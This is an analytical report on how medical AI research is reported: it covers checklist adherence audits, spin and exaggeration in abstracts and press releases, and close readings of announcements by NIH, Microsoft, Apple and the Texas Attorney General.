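| Prompts | Ko and colleagues | 20 of 74 (27%) | The system prompt |
| Prompts | Jeong and colleagues | 0 of 8 | System prompt, user prompt and model settings |
| Code | Yan and colleagues | 7 of 30 (23%) | Sharing of the code |
| Code | Ko and colleagues | 31 of 74 (42%) | A statement on whether and how others can get the system or its code |
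| Code | Martindale and colleagues | 42% of 65 | The same statement, or the item did not apply |
| Data | Yan and colleagues | 12 of 30 (40%) | Data that are public or available on request |

Only one row of the table covers training data. Suh and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Cha did not score whether papers described an LLM's training data. Any low scores would have partly reflected what developers withhold, but without scores, readers cannot tell from these audits how many LLM papers even acknowledged that this information was missing.

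Yan and colleagues overstate data sharing when they write that 40% of the studies shared their full datasets. Their own list of the 30 studies shows three with public data and nine that offered data on request, which together make 40%. An offer is much weaker than a public file, because the authors can refuse or fail to reply. A smaller problem is that the list marks the code of nine studies as open source, while the checklist result of 23% corresponds to seven.

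### Whether guidelines have improved reporting

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the original 1996 CONSORT checklist had substantially improved reports of randomised trials. Checklists for AI could plausibly do the same, but the evidence so far is weak.

Suh and colleagues compared papers published before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first went online. The share reporting full prompts fell from 51.6% of 124 papers to 30.3% of 122. The shares giving the exact version (26.6% before, 28.7% after) and an access date (37.1% before, 34.4% after) hardly changed. The fall in full prompts was the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

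The comparison does not show that the guideline made reporting worse. The later group covers only five months, and Suh and colleagues sorted papers by publication date rather than submission date. Peer review and editing often take months, so many of the later papers were probably written before TRIPOD-LLM was available. MI-CLEAR-LLM, the other list behind the audit, did not appear until September 2024. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about how using either list affects reporting.

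Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Much of it was a shift from full prompts to partial ones. The share of papers with full prompts fell by 21 percentage points, while the share with only examples rose by 14 and the share with nothing rose by seven. The kinds of study also changed. For instance, extracting data from radiology reports became a more common topic, although that change could have been due to chance. Suh and colleagues did not test whether such changes explain the fall.

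Newer papers are a fairer test of whether guidelines improve reporting, and the results are not encouraging. Most of the rehabilitation papers that Cha reviewed came out after TRIPOD-LLM, yet only 28% included a full prompt. Ko and colleagues found no difference between publication years, from 2023 to 2026, on any CONSORT-AI item. In the review of 325 tumour-imaging studies, however, CLAIM scores rose over the years. That rise could have come from the guideline, stricter reviewers or a field that was maturing anyway.

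Trial reports that cite the CONSORT-AI guideline tend to be more complete. In the trials that Ko and colleagues audited, the nine reports that cited it met 64.0% of the applicable items, against 46.6% for the rest. Martindale and colleagues found a median of 96% among trials that cited CONSORT-AI and 84% among those that cited no guideline. The guideline may not explain the whole difference, because careful authors may be more likely both to cite a guideline and to write a full report. In Ko and colleagues' audit, reports that cited CONSORT-AI were also not detectably more or less likely to meet the item on the AI system's version.

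Few authors cite the list. Martindale and colleagues found citations to it in 10 of 65 trials (15%), and Ko and colleagues in 9 of 74 reports (12%). Even if the guidelines work, most authors are either not yet using them or not reporting that they do.

### Journals that require a checklist

Journals could improve reporting by refusing to consider papers without a completed CONSORT-AI checklist. In May 2023, Martindale and colleagues read the instructions to authors of the 52 journals that had published the 65 trials they reviewed. Two of the journals, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*, required CONSORT-AI, and a third recommended it. The CONSORT-AI group had already contacted the editors of more than 110 journals.

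The two trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI satisfied every item, compared with a median of 90% of items for the other 63. Two trials are far too few to show that the rule works. Martindale and colleagues also checked the journals' rules some time after the trials came out, so the rules may not have been in force when the authors submitted their papers.

A larger comparison involves the general CONSORT checklist from 2010, which has no items on AI. The 30 trials in journals that required it satisfied a median of 92% of all items, compared with 82% for the 35 trials in journals that did not. But the first group also did better on the items specific to AI, with 86% against 79%, and the general checklist can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, journals that require checklists also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, a possibility that Martindale and colleagues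 raise. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* (2026) cites similar evidence for imaging, where studies in journals with higher impact factors tend to score better on CLAIM.

That leaves the effect of a journal mandate unproven. To measure it, a journal would have to require the checklist for a random selection of submissions and compare the published papers with the others. A mandate is still a precaution that takes little effort, since filling in a form is quick compared with running a trial. Martindale and colleagues suggest making it easier with a submission system in which authors select their study type and receive the right checklist.

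### Software that checks papers

Checking a paper by hand can take hours, which is one reason editors may not do it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested whether LLMs could do this. In April 2024 they gave six models the text of 41 trials of AI systems and asked which of 11 CONSORT-AI items each trial reported. They then compared the answers with those in a published review of the same trials.

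The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the review on 86.5% of the judgments, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, on 61.9%. Even the best model disagreed with the review on about one or two of the 11 items per paper. All six models did poorly on three items, including whether the paper stated the version of the AI.

Some of the disagreement may come from the human reviewers. Luo and colleagues also scored the 41 trials themselves, and their agreement with the published review was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two teams of experts read the same papers with the same list but gave different answers on a fair number of items, and an LLM cannot match both teams on those items.

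All six models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. The larger gap in the evidence is that Luo and colleagues tested the software on papers already in print, so the experiment doesn't show whether authors add the missing facts when software points them out before publication.

### Why adherence scores can mislead

The results for version reporting in the table range from 1% to 77%, probably partly because the scoring rules differed. Huo and colleagues wanted a full description of the version. Cha accepted an "exact model or version", which could be easier to satisfy. Ko and colleagues split the item into several questions, including whether the version had changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one. A report had to answer every question that applied, so one that gave the exact snapshot but didn't say whether the version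 had changed would have failed.

Giving partial credit can change a result just as much. Only 12.2% of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed fully described how the researchers obtained and selected the input data, but on average the reports answered 46.2% of the questions on this topic. For human interaction with the AI, 33.8% of reports gave a full description, and the average share of questions answered was 68.7%. Both calculations are legitimate, but headlines usually include only one.

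Auditors also differ in how they count items that do not apply. Suppose an audit covers 20 papers, an item is irrelevant to ten of them, and two of the other ten report it. An auditor who leaves out the irrelevant cases gets two out of ten, or 20%. One who counts them as reported gets 12 out of 20, or 60%. Ko and colleagues used the first method, and Martindale and colleagues used the second. This is one reason to be careful when comparing their results on poor-quality input, an item that 0% of trials satisfied in Ko's audit and 63% in Martindale's. Another reason is that the technologies differ. A blurred image is easy to define, but it is much less clear what poor-quality input means when a patient types questions into a chatbot.

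An audit's findings also depend on where the auditors look. Suh and colleagues counted prompts in supplements, and Ko and colleagues also consulted protocols and trial registrations. An audit limited to the main article would mark down authors for putting details in a supplement, which TRIPOD+AI allows.

Some low reporting scores reflect how a study was done rather than what its paper left out. When trials let participants type freely, Ko and colleagues recorded them as not reporting how the input was selected, because the participants had chosen it themselves. A report could say this and still fail the item. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of dental imaging, lists external validation among the poorly reported items because none of the studies had done any, which is a serious weakness in the studies but not an omission from the papers.

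An overall score does not show which facts are missing. Martindale and colleagues used 51 items, so a trial that met all of them except reporting the AI system's version would score 98%. Most checklists give essential facts the same weight as facts that readers could easily look up. The results for individual items are more useful than the total to a buyer, or to a researcher who wants to repeat a study.

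Low scores do not necessarily mean that authors ignored a guideline, because it may not have existed when they wrote. The oesophageal cancer studies date from 2016 to 2024, and TRIPOD+AI came out only in 2024. The 137 studies that Huo and colleagues audited came before any of the LLM reporting checklists. The audits still show what information readers were missing, which matters whether or not a guideline existed at the time.

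A common scoring tool would remove some of these differences. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues in March 2026, provides one with 37 main items, divided into 136 smaller elements with set scoring rules. It has separate forms for studies that develop a model, evaluate one or do both, so auditors should less often have to decide which items apply. But it follows TRIPOD+AI, which has no separate item for a model's version, so auditors of LLM studies would still need another way to score that.

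## Do press releases and abstracts make medical AI sound better than the results?

Abstracts of medical AI papers often overstate the results. Many claim that a model matches or beats doctors without calling for further trials, and some recommend everyday use of models that the researchers had not tested on outside data. The evidence on press releases is less direct, because the large studies of releases cover health research in general and don't report AI separately. These studies still show where the wording of a claim gets stronger between the paper, the release and the news story.

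### Health research in general: from paper to release to news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They scored the strength of the claims in each document, using a seven-level scale for causal claims. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low on that scale, "might increase" ranks higher and "increases" ranks at the top. They counted a release as exaggerated if it said "increases" where the paper said "associated with".

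They did the same for advice to readers and for conclusions about people drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They always used the paper as the baseline, so the method detects wording stronger than the paper's but misses any exaggeration in the paper itself.

Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from leading journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015.

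| Source of releases | Kind of exaggeration | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Journals, 2011 | Cause from correlation | 21% | 80% | 26% |
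| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Cause from correlation | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Animals to humans | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims are very stable across the three samples, but the results for advice vary, and in the last sample the link between release and news disappeared. Bratton and colleagues suspect that this is because of how exaggerated advice is defined. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a journalist adds that readers shouldn't overindulge, the scoring counts that sensible warning as exaggeration because the paper didn't include it.

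Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage, but there is little evidence that exaggeration brings it. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Exaggerated releases had no consistent advantage in the journal and 2014–15 samples either. In one Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues, however, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

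Caution doesn't seem to cost coverage either. For their 2016 paper, Sumner and colleagues pooled the journal and university releases and looked for caveats, such as a statement that the study could not establish cause. Only 14% of releases making causal or correlational claims had one. Of those, 63% got news coverage, compared with 47% of releases without a caveat. Journalists also passed the caveats on fairly often: 46% of news stories included one when the release did, and 10% when it didn't. (The paper's abstract puts the odds ratio for this at 9.5 and its main text at 7.6. The percentages fit the lower figure.)

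### Some of it starts in the abstract

A press release can repeat its paper faithfully and still mislead if the paper's abstract oversells the results. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, looked for this kind of spin in 70 releases about randomised trials. They defined spin as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the experimental treatment, whether or not anyone intended it. In a typical case, the treatment failed on the trial's main outcome but the abstract dwells on a subgroup that did well.

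Spin appeared in 28 of the 70 abstract conclusions (40%) and 33 of the 70 press releases (47%). It appeared in 26 of the 28 releases whose abstracts had spin, compared with 7 of the other 42. Releases written by press officers had spin no more often than the rest. In an analysis that also considered journal type and trial size, spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release.

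Yavchitz and colleagues also tested whether spin affected how readers judged the treatments. Pairs of assessors judged each treatment from the full paper, and other pairs judged it from the press release alone. Those reading the papers judged the treatment beneficial in 38 of 70 cases, compared with 55 for those reading the releases. Identifying spin takes judgment, though, and two reviewers working independently agreed only moderately on where it was (average kappa 0.56).

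This seems to conflict with the UK studies, which traced exaggeration to the release, but the difference is mostly in what each compared the wording with. Yavchitz's team used the trial's results, and the UK researchers used the paper's wording. A claim can be too strong in the paper and get stronger in the release. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) estimated that 40% of 168 papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims. The UK method would not have counted a release as exaggerated if it had copied those claims word for word.

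Scientists share responsibility for press releases with press officers. Sumner and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that scientists usually help draft university releases and approve them before they go out.

### Do exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news?

All these figures are correlations, so they don't show that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. For instance, a press officer and a journalist might each turn a paper on stress in pregnant mice into a claim about pregnant women, even if the journalist never saw the release. A direct effect is still plausible, because journalists work from releases and often reuse their quotations and figures.

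A before-and-after comparison gives a little more evidence that press releases influence news. Bratton and colleagues found that causal overstatement in releases fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, just after the first UK study came out. The fall in news stories, from 30% to 20%, was not statistically significant. They calculated that if 70% of stories overstated when the release did and 15% when it didn't, the rate in news would have been about 30% in 2014 and 22% in 2015, close to what they saw. But the comparison can't show why overstatement in releases fell. It was 19% in 2011, on a similar definition, so the 2014 rate may have been unusually high.

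The better test is an experiment, and Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran one with nine UK press offices. The offices sent in 312 draft releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups:

- 64 drafts got suggestions for matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with direct causal language for experiments and words such as "may" for observational studies.
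- 79 got a sentence saying whether the study could establish cause.
- 80 got both.
- 89 got an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers then scored the 2,257 resulting news items without knowing which group each release was in.

The trial found only a small effect when releases were compared by the group they were randomly assigned to. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the release was in a group assigned wording suggestions, and in 52% when it wasn't. This difference was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from the group that received both changes. The figures were 62% and 60% for the main claims in news stories, and 15% and 10% for statements about causality, but neither difference was significant. News coverage did not fall detectably, and 55% of releases got some coverage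 with or without the suggestions.

The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because many of the control releases were already cautious. For observational studies, the main claim was suitably cautious in 82% of final releases that had received no wording suggestions and 91% of those that had. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of random group. The main claim in the news was suitably cautious 64% of the time when the release was cautious and 34% when it wasn't. Even if the release wording caused that whole 30-point gap, a nine-point rise in the share of cautious releases would raise the share of cautious news by less than three points.

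The comparison by final wording also gave a much larger difference for headlines (60% against 32% across all studies), but this is again a correlation. Press offices that write cautiously may differ in other ways, such as the kind of research they promote. The trial therefore gives modest experimental support for the idea that wording carries over from releases to headlines, but the size of the effect remains uncertain. The more practical result is that press officers have little reason to fear that careful wording will lose them coverage.

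### Claims in papers about medical AI

The overstatements specific to AI papers are usually claims that a model is better than doctors, or ready for the clinic, based only on a test with stored images or records.

Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors at reading medical images. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which in these studies were mostly convolutional networks. The search ended in June 2019, so the review shows how researchers wrote about an earlier generation of systems and is not evidence of what current ones can do.

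In 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians:

| Claim in the abstract | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI superior | 23 |
| AI comparable or better | 13 |
| AI comparable | 25 |
| AI helps clinicians perform better | 14 |
| AI not superior | 2 |
| No specific comment | 4 |

Only nine abstracts mentioned that prospective trials were still needed, and none of the 23 that called the AI superior did. Yet only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, six of them in a real clinical setting. The typical study compared the AI with four experts. In seven papers, the researchers said in the discussion that doctors could now use the algorithm, though it had been tested prospectively in real conditions in only two.

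A true claim of superiority isn't spin, and Nagendran and colleagues did not check each claim against what later happened in practice. They described the only two randomised trials then published, which had opposite results. A system for diagnosing cataracts in children was 98% accurate in a non-randomised study but 87% accurate in the trial, where senior consultants reached 99%. In the other trial, software that pointed out polyps during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 20% to 29%. Early results were therefore a poor guide to performance in a trial, which is why the missing caveat mattered.

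In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) reviewed 62 papers from 2019 that used machine learning to predict cancer outcomes such as survival. In 35 of the papers (56%), they found strong words such as "superior", "accurate" or "novel" that the methods and results didn't justify. In 17 papers, such words appeared in the abstract.

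The review also found a less visible fault. In 15 papers (24%, though the review's abstract gives 27%), the results didn't match the analyses planned in the methods section. Thirteen contained extra analyses, and the other two left some out. One of those two presented only two of five planned algorithms, and the other presented only the "most robust" of four. A reader who sees only the best of four models will probably overestimate how well the method works.

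Comparisons between models were often unfair. Nineteen papers declared a new model better than earlier ones, but only one paper in the review had formally tested its model against an existing one on the same patients. The rest compared their scores with those reported in the earlier papers, whose patients' outcomes may have been easier or harder to predict. Dhiman and colleagues also object to comparing a flexible neural network with a basic regression that the researchers hadn't allowed to fit curves or interactions.

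The choice of measure can also make a model look better than it is. Of the 62 abstracts, 38 reported discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC. Only three abstracts reported calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. Suppose a model overestimates every patient's risk of dying by ten percentage points. The patients' ranking is the same as it would be with the correct risks, so the AUROC is too, and an abstract that gives only the AUROC would not reveal the error.

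*Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) reviewed a broader set of 152 prediction-model studies from 2018 and 2019. The clearest fault was in recommendations for clinical use. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the model for daily practice, and 20 of those studies had no external validation. This is stronger evidence of spin than a count of adjectives, because a reader can check whether a study had external validation without judging its tone.

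The most recent figures come from Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on the quality of scientific publishing. They read 423 medical AI studies published in 2023 and defined spin as distorting findings to make a tool look more beneficial than it is. They don't give a single rate for spin, but they report several signs of it:

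- 56% of studies had abstract conclusions that focused selectively on significant results.
- 71% used strong statements in the body, such as "clearly shows".
- 24% recommended clinical use with no external validation in the same study.
- 9% had leading words in the title.

They also found "qualifiers" that made findings sound stronger than warranted in 48% of abstracts. Their examples are "might" and "very", but "might" normally weakens a claim, and Adams's team treated it as the right word for uncertain evidence. The 48% figure therefore needs caution, as does the 71%, since some studies do clearly show something. In most cases one reviewer did the scoring alone and consulted a second only when unsure. The figure for recommendations without external validation depends least on judgment, although some of those models may have had an external test in another paper.

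It isn't clear that AI papers contain more spin than other medical papers. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* used an LLM to score 663 psychiatry abstracts and found possible or probable spin in 44.6%. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* found at least one instance in 88.4% of papers on hip and knee replacement, and cites earlier reviews with rates from 9.7% in lung cancer studies to 100% in trials of implanted defibrillators. Differing definitions probably explain much of that range. To compare AI with other fields, the same reviewers would have to score both sets of papers by the same rules.

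### Overstating a result and failing to say what was tested

Overstatement makes a finding sound better than the evidence allows. Underspecification leaves out details of what the researchers tested, such as the model type, the version or the data. A text can have either fault without the other. The sentence "An AI detected the disease with 94% accuracy" can be true but underspecified. A press release could give a model's name, snapshot date and training data in full, yet overstate the result by claiming after one test on stored X-rays that the model is ready to replace radiologists.

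Softer wording corrects an overstatement, but only adding the missing facts corrects an omission. "An AI may detect the disease with 94% accuracy" is no more informative than the same claim without "may."

Overstatement and omission can also occur together, and the missing facts then make the overstatement harder to spot. Dhiman and colleagues quote a discussion section in which one model "achieved superior performance", with no results given for the models it was compared with. Readers could not tell from that passage whether "superior" meant a large improvement or a trivial one. Twenty of the 32 papers that compared their own models in the discussion singled out one as the best in this way.

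Research on wording has mostly measured overstatement. Several of the studies counted some missing facts as well, but not the ones that identify an AI system:

| Study | What it counted as overstatement | Missing facts it also counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, 2014 | Release or news stronger than the paper | Basic study facts, such as sample size |
| Yavchitz and colleagues | Undue emphasis on a treatment's benefit | Sample size, funding, safety, limitations |
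| Adams and colleagues | Causal wording that didn't fit the evidence | Whether the study could establish cause |
| Dhiman and colleagues | Unjustified strong words, unfair comparisons | Protocol, calibration, confidence intervals |
| Yuan and Tan | Strong wording, selective conclusions, unsupported recommendations | None reported |

Nagendran and colleagues checked how completely the papers described their methods, as audits of reporting completeness do, but they didn't look at press releases.

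Searches of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and of a large preprint server found no study of how often press releases about medical AI name the model type, the version or the training data, though one may exist elsewhere. This report therefore has no percentage for these omissions comparable to the one Sumner's team calculated for exaggerated advice.

The nearest substitute is Yavchitz and colleagues' analysis of 70 trial releases. Of these, 93% gave the sample size and 66% the length of follow-up, but only 36% gave the source of funding, 34% mentioned safety and 14% mentioned the study's limitations. In 41%, the main results appeared without numbers. All 70 stated the study design, partly because the search looked for words such as "randomised". The releases date from 2009 and 2010 and concern drugs, operations and other treatments, so they can't supply a rate for AI. They do show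 that a release can include some basic facts but omit others that readers need to judge the result.

The trial by Adams and colleagues gives some reason to think that adding facts would help. Their sentence about causality told readers what kind of study it was, as well as adding caution. The information appeared in 20% of news stories when the final release had such a sentence, compared with fewer than 1% when it didn't. That comparison is correlational, and most stories left the information out even when the release included it. Still, journalists can hardly report a model's version or training data if neither the release nor the paper gives it.

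A study of press releases about medical AI would need to score each release together with its paper, because the remedy depends on which of them first left information out. If the paper doesn't give the exact model version, as most of the audited LLM studies in radiology didn't, press officers have to ask the researchers for it.

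## What do particular announcements name, and what do they leave out?

Readers can check each of the following four announcements, at least in part, against other documents. Each has its own reason for inclusion:

- A public agency's release about a paper that anyone can read. NIH (2024), the US government's medical research agency, announced how an AI model had done on a medical picture quiz.
- A technology company's announcement with a research paper published alongside it. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presented Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO.
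- A company's release about a device that FDA authorised in 2025 or 2026 and that has a public device summary. Apple (2025) introduced alerts for high blood pressure on its watches.
- A government release about a disputed accuracy claim. The Texas Attorney General's release of September 2024 concerns Pieces Technologies, a company that sells AI summaries to hospitals.

Because these four cases were selected, they can show how announcements leave information out, but not how often. None is a university press release from the past year, so they also can't show how university press offices write about AI now.

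The table covers only what the announcements themselves contain.

| Fact | NIH | King and Nori, for Microsoft | Apple | Texas Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | "Multimodal AI model", GPT-4V | Software that directs a language model, OpenAI's o3 | "Advanced machine learning" | "Generative AI" |
| Version | None | "o3", with no dated snapshot | None, but it needs watchOS 26 | None |
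| Training data | None | None | "Multiple studies", over 100,000 people | None |
| Test data | 207 quiz questions | 304 published cases | A clinical study of over 2,000 people | None |
| Comparison group | Nine physicians, with and without reference sources | 21 physicians from the US and UK | None | None |
| Setting | An online quiz | Simulated cases, research only | Everyday wear, over 30-day periods | At least four Texas hospitals |
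| Stated limits | Faulty explanations, small study | Everyday cases untested, doctors worked without books or colleagues | Misses some cases, unsuitable for three groups | Accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" |

### A quiz result without the scores

NIH opened its announcement by reporting that "an artificial intelligence (AI) model" had answered the quiz questions "with high accuracy". The main text doesn't name the model until the tenth paragraph, where NIH identifies it as GPT-4V, a form of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. The name appears earlier in the picture caption. The announcement doesn't mention OpenAI, which makes the model.

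The NIH release has no scores either. NIH wrote that the model chose the correct diagnosis more often than physicians working from memory ("closed-book") but less often than physicians who could look things up ("open-book"). *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 81.6% for the model, 77.8% for the closed-book physicians and 95.2% for the open-book physicians. The model's lead over the closed-book physicians was only eight questions out of 207 and was not statistically significant. The open-book physicians beat the model by 28 questions. Someone reading the release would think both differences were equally well supported.

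The physicians' score is also unstable because only one physician answered each question. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician answer the 34 internal medicine questions, the two physicians' answers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). A different group of nine physicians could easily have answered eight more or eight fewer questions correctly.

The researchers don't report which snapshot of GPT-4V they tested. They used the ChatGPT website, in October 2023 for the first 100 questions and in March 2024 for the other 107. If the model changed over those five months, the 81.6% is an average of two models. According to the review *Advancing medical imaging with language models*, Buckley and others also tested GPT-4V on this quiz in October 2023 and got 61% on 936 questions. Older questions or a different prompt might explain the gap, but someone who knows only the model's name can't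 tell which score to expect.

In other respects this is a good release. NIH gave the number of questions, described the prompt, explained the two conditions for the physicians and called the study small. It also put the model's mistakes in the first paragraph. Jin and colleagues found flaws in the reasoning behind 35.5% of the model's correct answers, most often because it had misread the image. NIH replaced that figure with "often", which weakened its warning.

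### Accuracy from one setup, savings from another

MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs a language model through a task. It has the model play a panel of five doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge one another and watch the cost. King and Nori began their announcement by claiming that the system diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, and did so more cost-effectively than the physicians. About halfway through, they specify that MAI-DxO reached 85.5% when used with o3.

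Both claims have support in the paper, but from different setups. These are the figures in the September 2025 version of Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*:

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setup | 79.9% | $2,396 |
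| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels per case | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The setup that scored 85.5% cost well over twice as much per case as the physicians. The one that cost less than the physicians scored 79.9%, which is still impressive. The paper's abstract reports the two separately. King and Nori include a chart on which a careful reader could tell them apart, but their wording makes it easy to combine the best accuracy with the lowest cost, though no setup achieved both.

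The table also shows that o3 accounts for most of the 65-point lead over physicians. Without any orchestrator, the model got 78.6% right. King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO "boosted" every model they tested, but they didn't give o3's own score in the text. For a hospital deciding whether to pay for the orchestrator, the relevant gain is about seven points at most, plus a possible saving on tests.

Some of the other missing facts matter less. King and Nori wrote that the physicians worked "on the same tasks", whereas Nori and colleagues scored the AI on all 304 cases and the physicians on the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the mismatch didn't give them an advantage. The paper also explains that most of the 56 came out after the models' training data ended, which makes memorisation unlikely. The announcement omits this, although it would strengthen Microsoft's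 case.

The choice of physicians matters more. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who in practice might refer a patient this puzzling to a specialist. King and Nori called them "experts" and discussed the limits of generalists further down, but never wrote that all the physicians were generalists. They also wrote that each physician had 5 to 20 years of experience. In the paper, the middle half of the group ranged from 6 to 24 years, so some must have had more than 20.

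The paper discloses how much of the test AI ran, but the announcement doesn't. A second OpenAI model, o4-mini, held the patient's file and released findings on request. When a physician or the AI asked for a test that the published case didn't include, o4-mini made up a plausible result. Then o3 marked the diagnoses, including its own. The researchers had human physicians check both models' work. The physicians found problems in eight of 508 released findings and mostly agreed with o3's marking. In four of the five disagreements, they thought o3 had been too strict. These checks make the result more credible.

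None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the researchers couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there. King and Nori do disclose a lot for a company announcement. They write that the system needs testing on everyday cases, that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, that the paper had not been peer reviewed and that nobody had approved the system for clinical use.

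Journalists filled the remaining gaps themselves. Mikhail (2025), in the *Fortune* article *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, wrote that the tool "is trained using" the US medical licensing exam. Neither the announcement nor the paper supports this, and King and Nori mention the exam only as an older way of testing AI. *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described a tool that combines several companies' models. The researchers tried many models, but for the headline results a single one, o3, played all five doctors. The mistake is understandable, because King and Nori had written about "orchestrating multiple language models".

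### A blood pressure alert without its detection rate

Apple's alert uses the optical sensor in its watches to record how blood vessels respond to each heartbeat. Software reviews the readings over 30 days and notifies the wearer if it finds consistent signs of hypertension. Apple put the main facts about training and testing in one paragraph of a long release about a new watch, and most of the limits in a footnote. The paragraph does include the warning that the feature "will not detect all instances of hypertension".

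According to the device summary that FDA (2025) posted, the feature had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3% in the clinical study, so it missed nearly three in five people with hypertension. Apple's warning would be just as true of a device that missed one in a hundred. Leaving out the sensitivity changes a reader's understanding more than any other omission in these cases.

A file from PMDA, Japan's device regulator, gives the counts behind nearly identical percentages. The watch alerted 243 of 589 people with hypertension and 100 people without it. Among the 1,516 who wore the watch for long enough and received no alert, 331 (22%) had hypertension, compared with 30% of everyone in the analysis, so getting no alert is only slightly reassuring. PMDA also lists the targets Apple set in advance, which were 30% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. The FDA summary records that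 the feature exceeded its targets but doesn't give them.

Apple predicted that the feature would notify over a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in its first year. If the ratio of correct to false alerts were the same as in the study, it would also notify about 410,000 people without hypertension. That number would be higher if hypertension is less common among wearers than it was among the study's participants.

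The size of the training data also needs unpacking. According to the summary, a deep-learning model first learned general patterns in the sensor readings of about 86,000 people, without being told who had hypertension. A simpler model then learned to recognise hypertension from about 9,800 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. So only about a tenth of the participants supplied the readings that the feature needed to learn the difference. (The two groups add up to 95,800, slightly below Apple's "over 100,000", and the summary doesn't explain the difference.)

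Two other facts appear only in the summary. Sensitivity was about a third lower in people under 60 than in older people, after adjustment for other differences, and similarly lower in people with a body mass index of 30 or less. The feature is therefore more likely to miss cases in younger, slimmer wearers. FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan that lets Apple retrain the model and change the rule for sending alerts. Any new model has to perform about as well as the original, and Apple has to update the instructions for use. But neither the release nor the summary gives a version number, so a wearer can't tell whether the 41.2% sensitivity still applies.

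Apple knew these things when it wrote the release, because it had written the device summary itself and dated it February 2025, more than six months earlier, although FDA posted a corrected copy in September. Apple (2025) used the same paragraph in an October release, after FDA had cleared the feature, and still left out the sensitivity. Waiting for clearance therefore probably doesn't explain why the first release, published two days before clearance, omitted it.

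Apple disclosed more elsewhere. 9to5Mac reported the company's estimate that the feature could alert "nearly half" of users with high blood pressure, a generous description of 41%. It also reported a specificity of 95.3% "in the Normal category". That figure excludes people whose blood pressure is raised but below the threshold for hypertension, and including them lowers it to 92.3%. Republic World's *Apple Watch Series 11 Uses AI to Notify Users* (2025) quotes an Apple vice president, Sumbul Ahmad Desai, as saying that the training data came from people enrolled in a heart and movement study.

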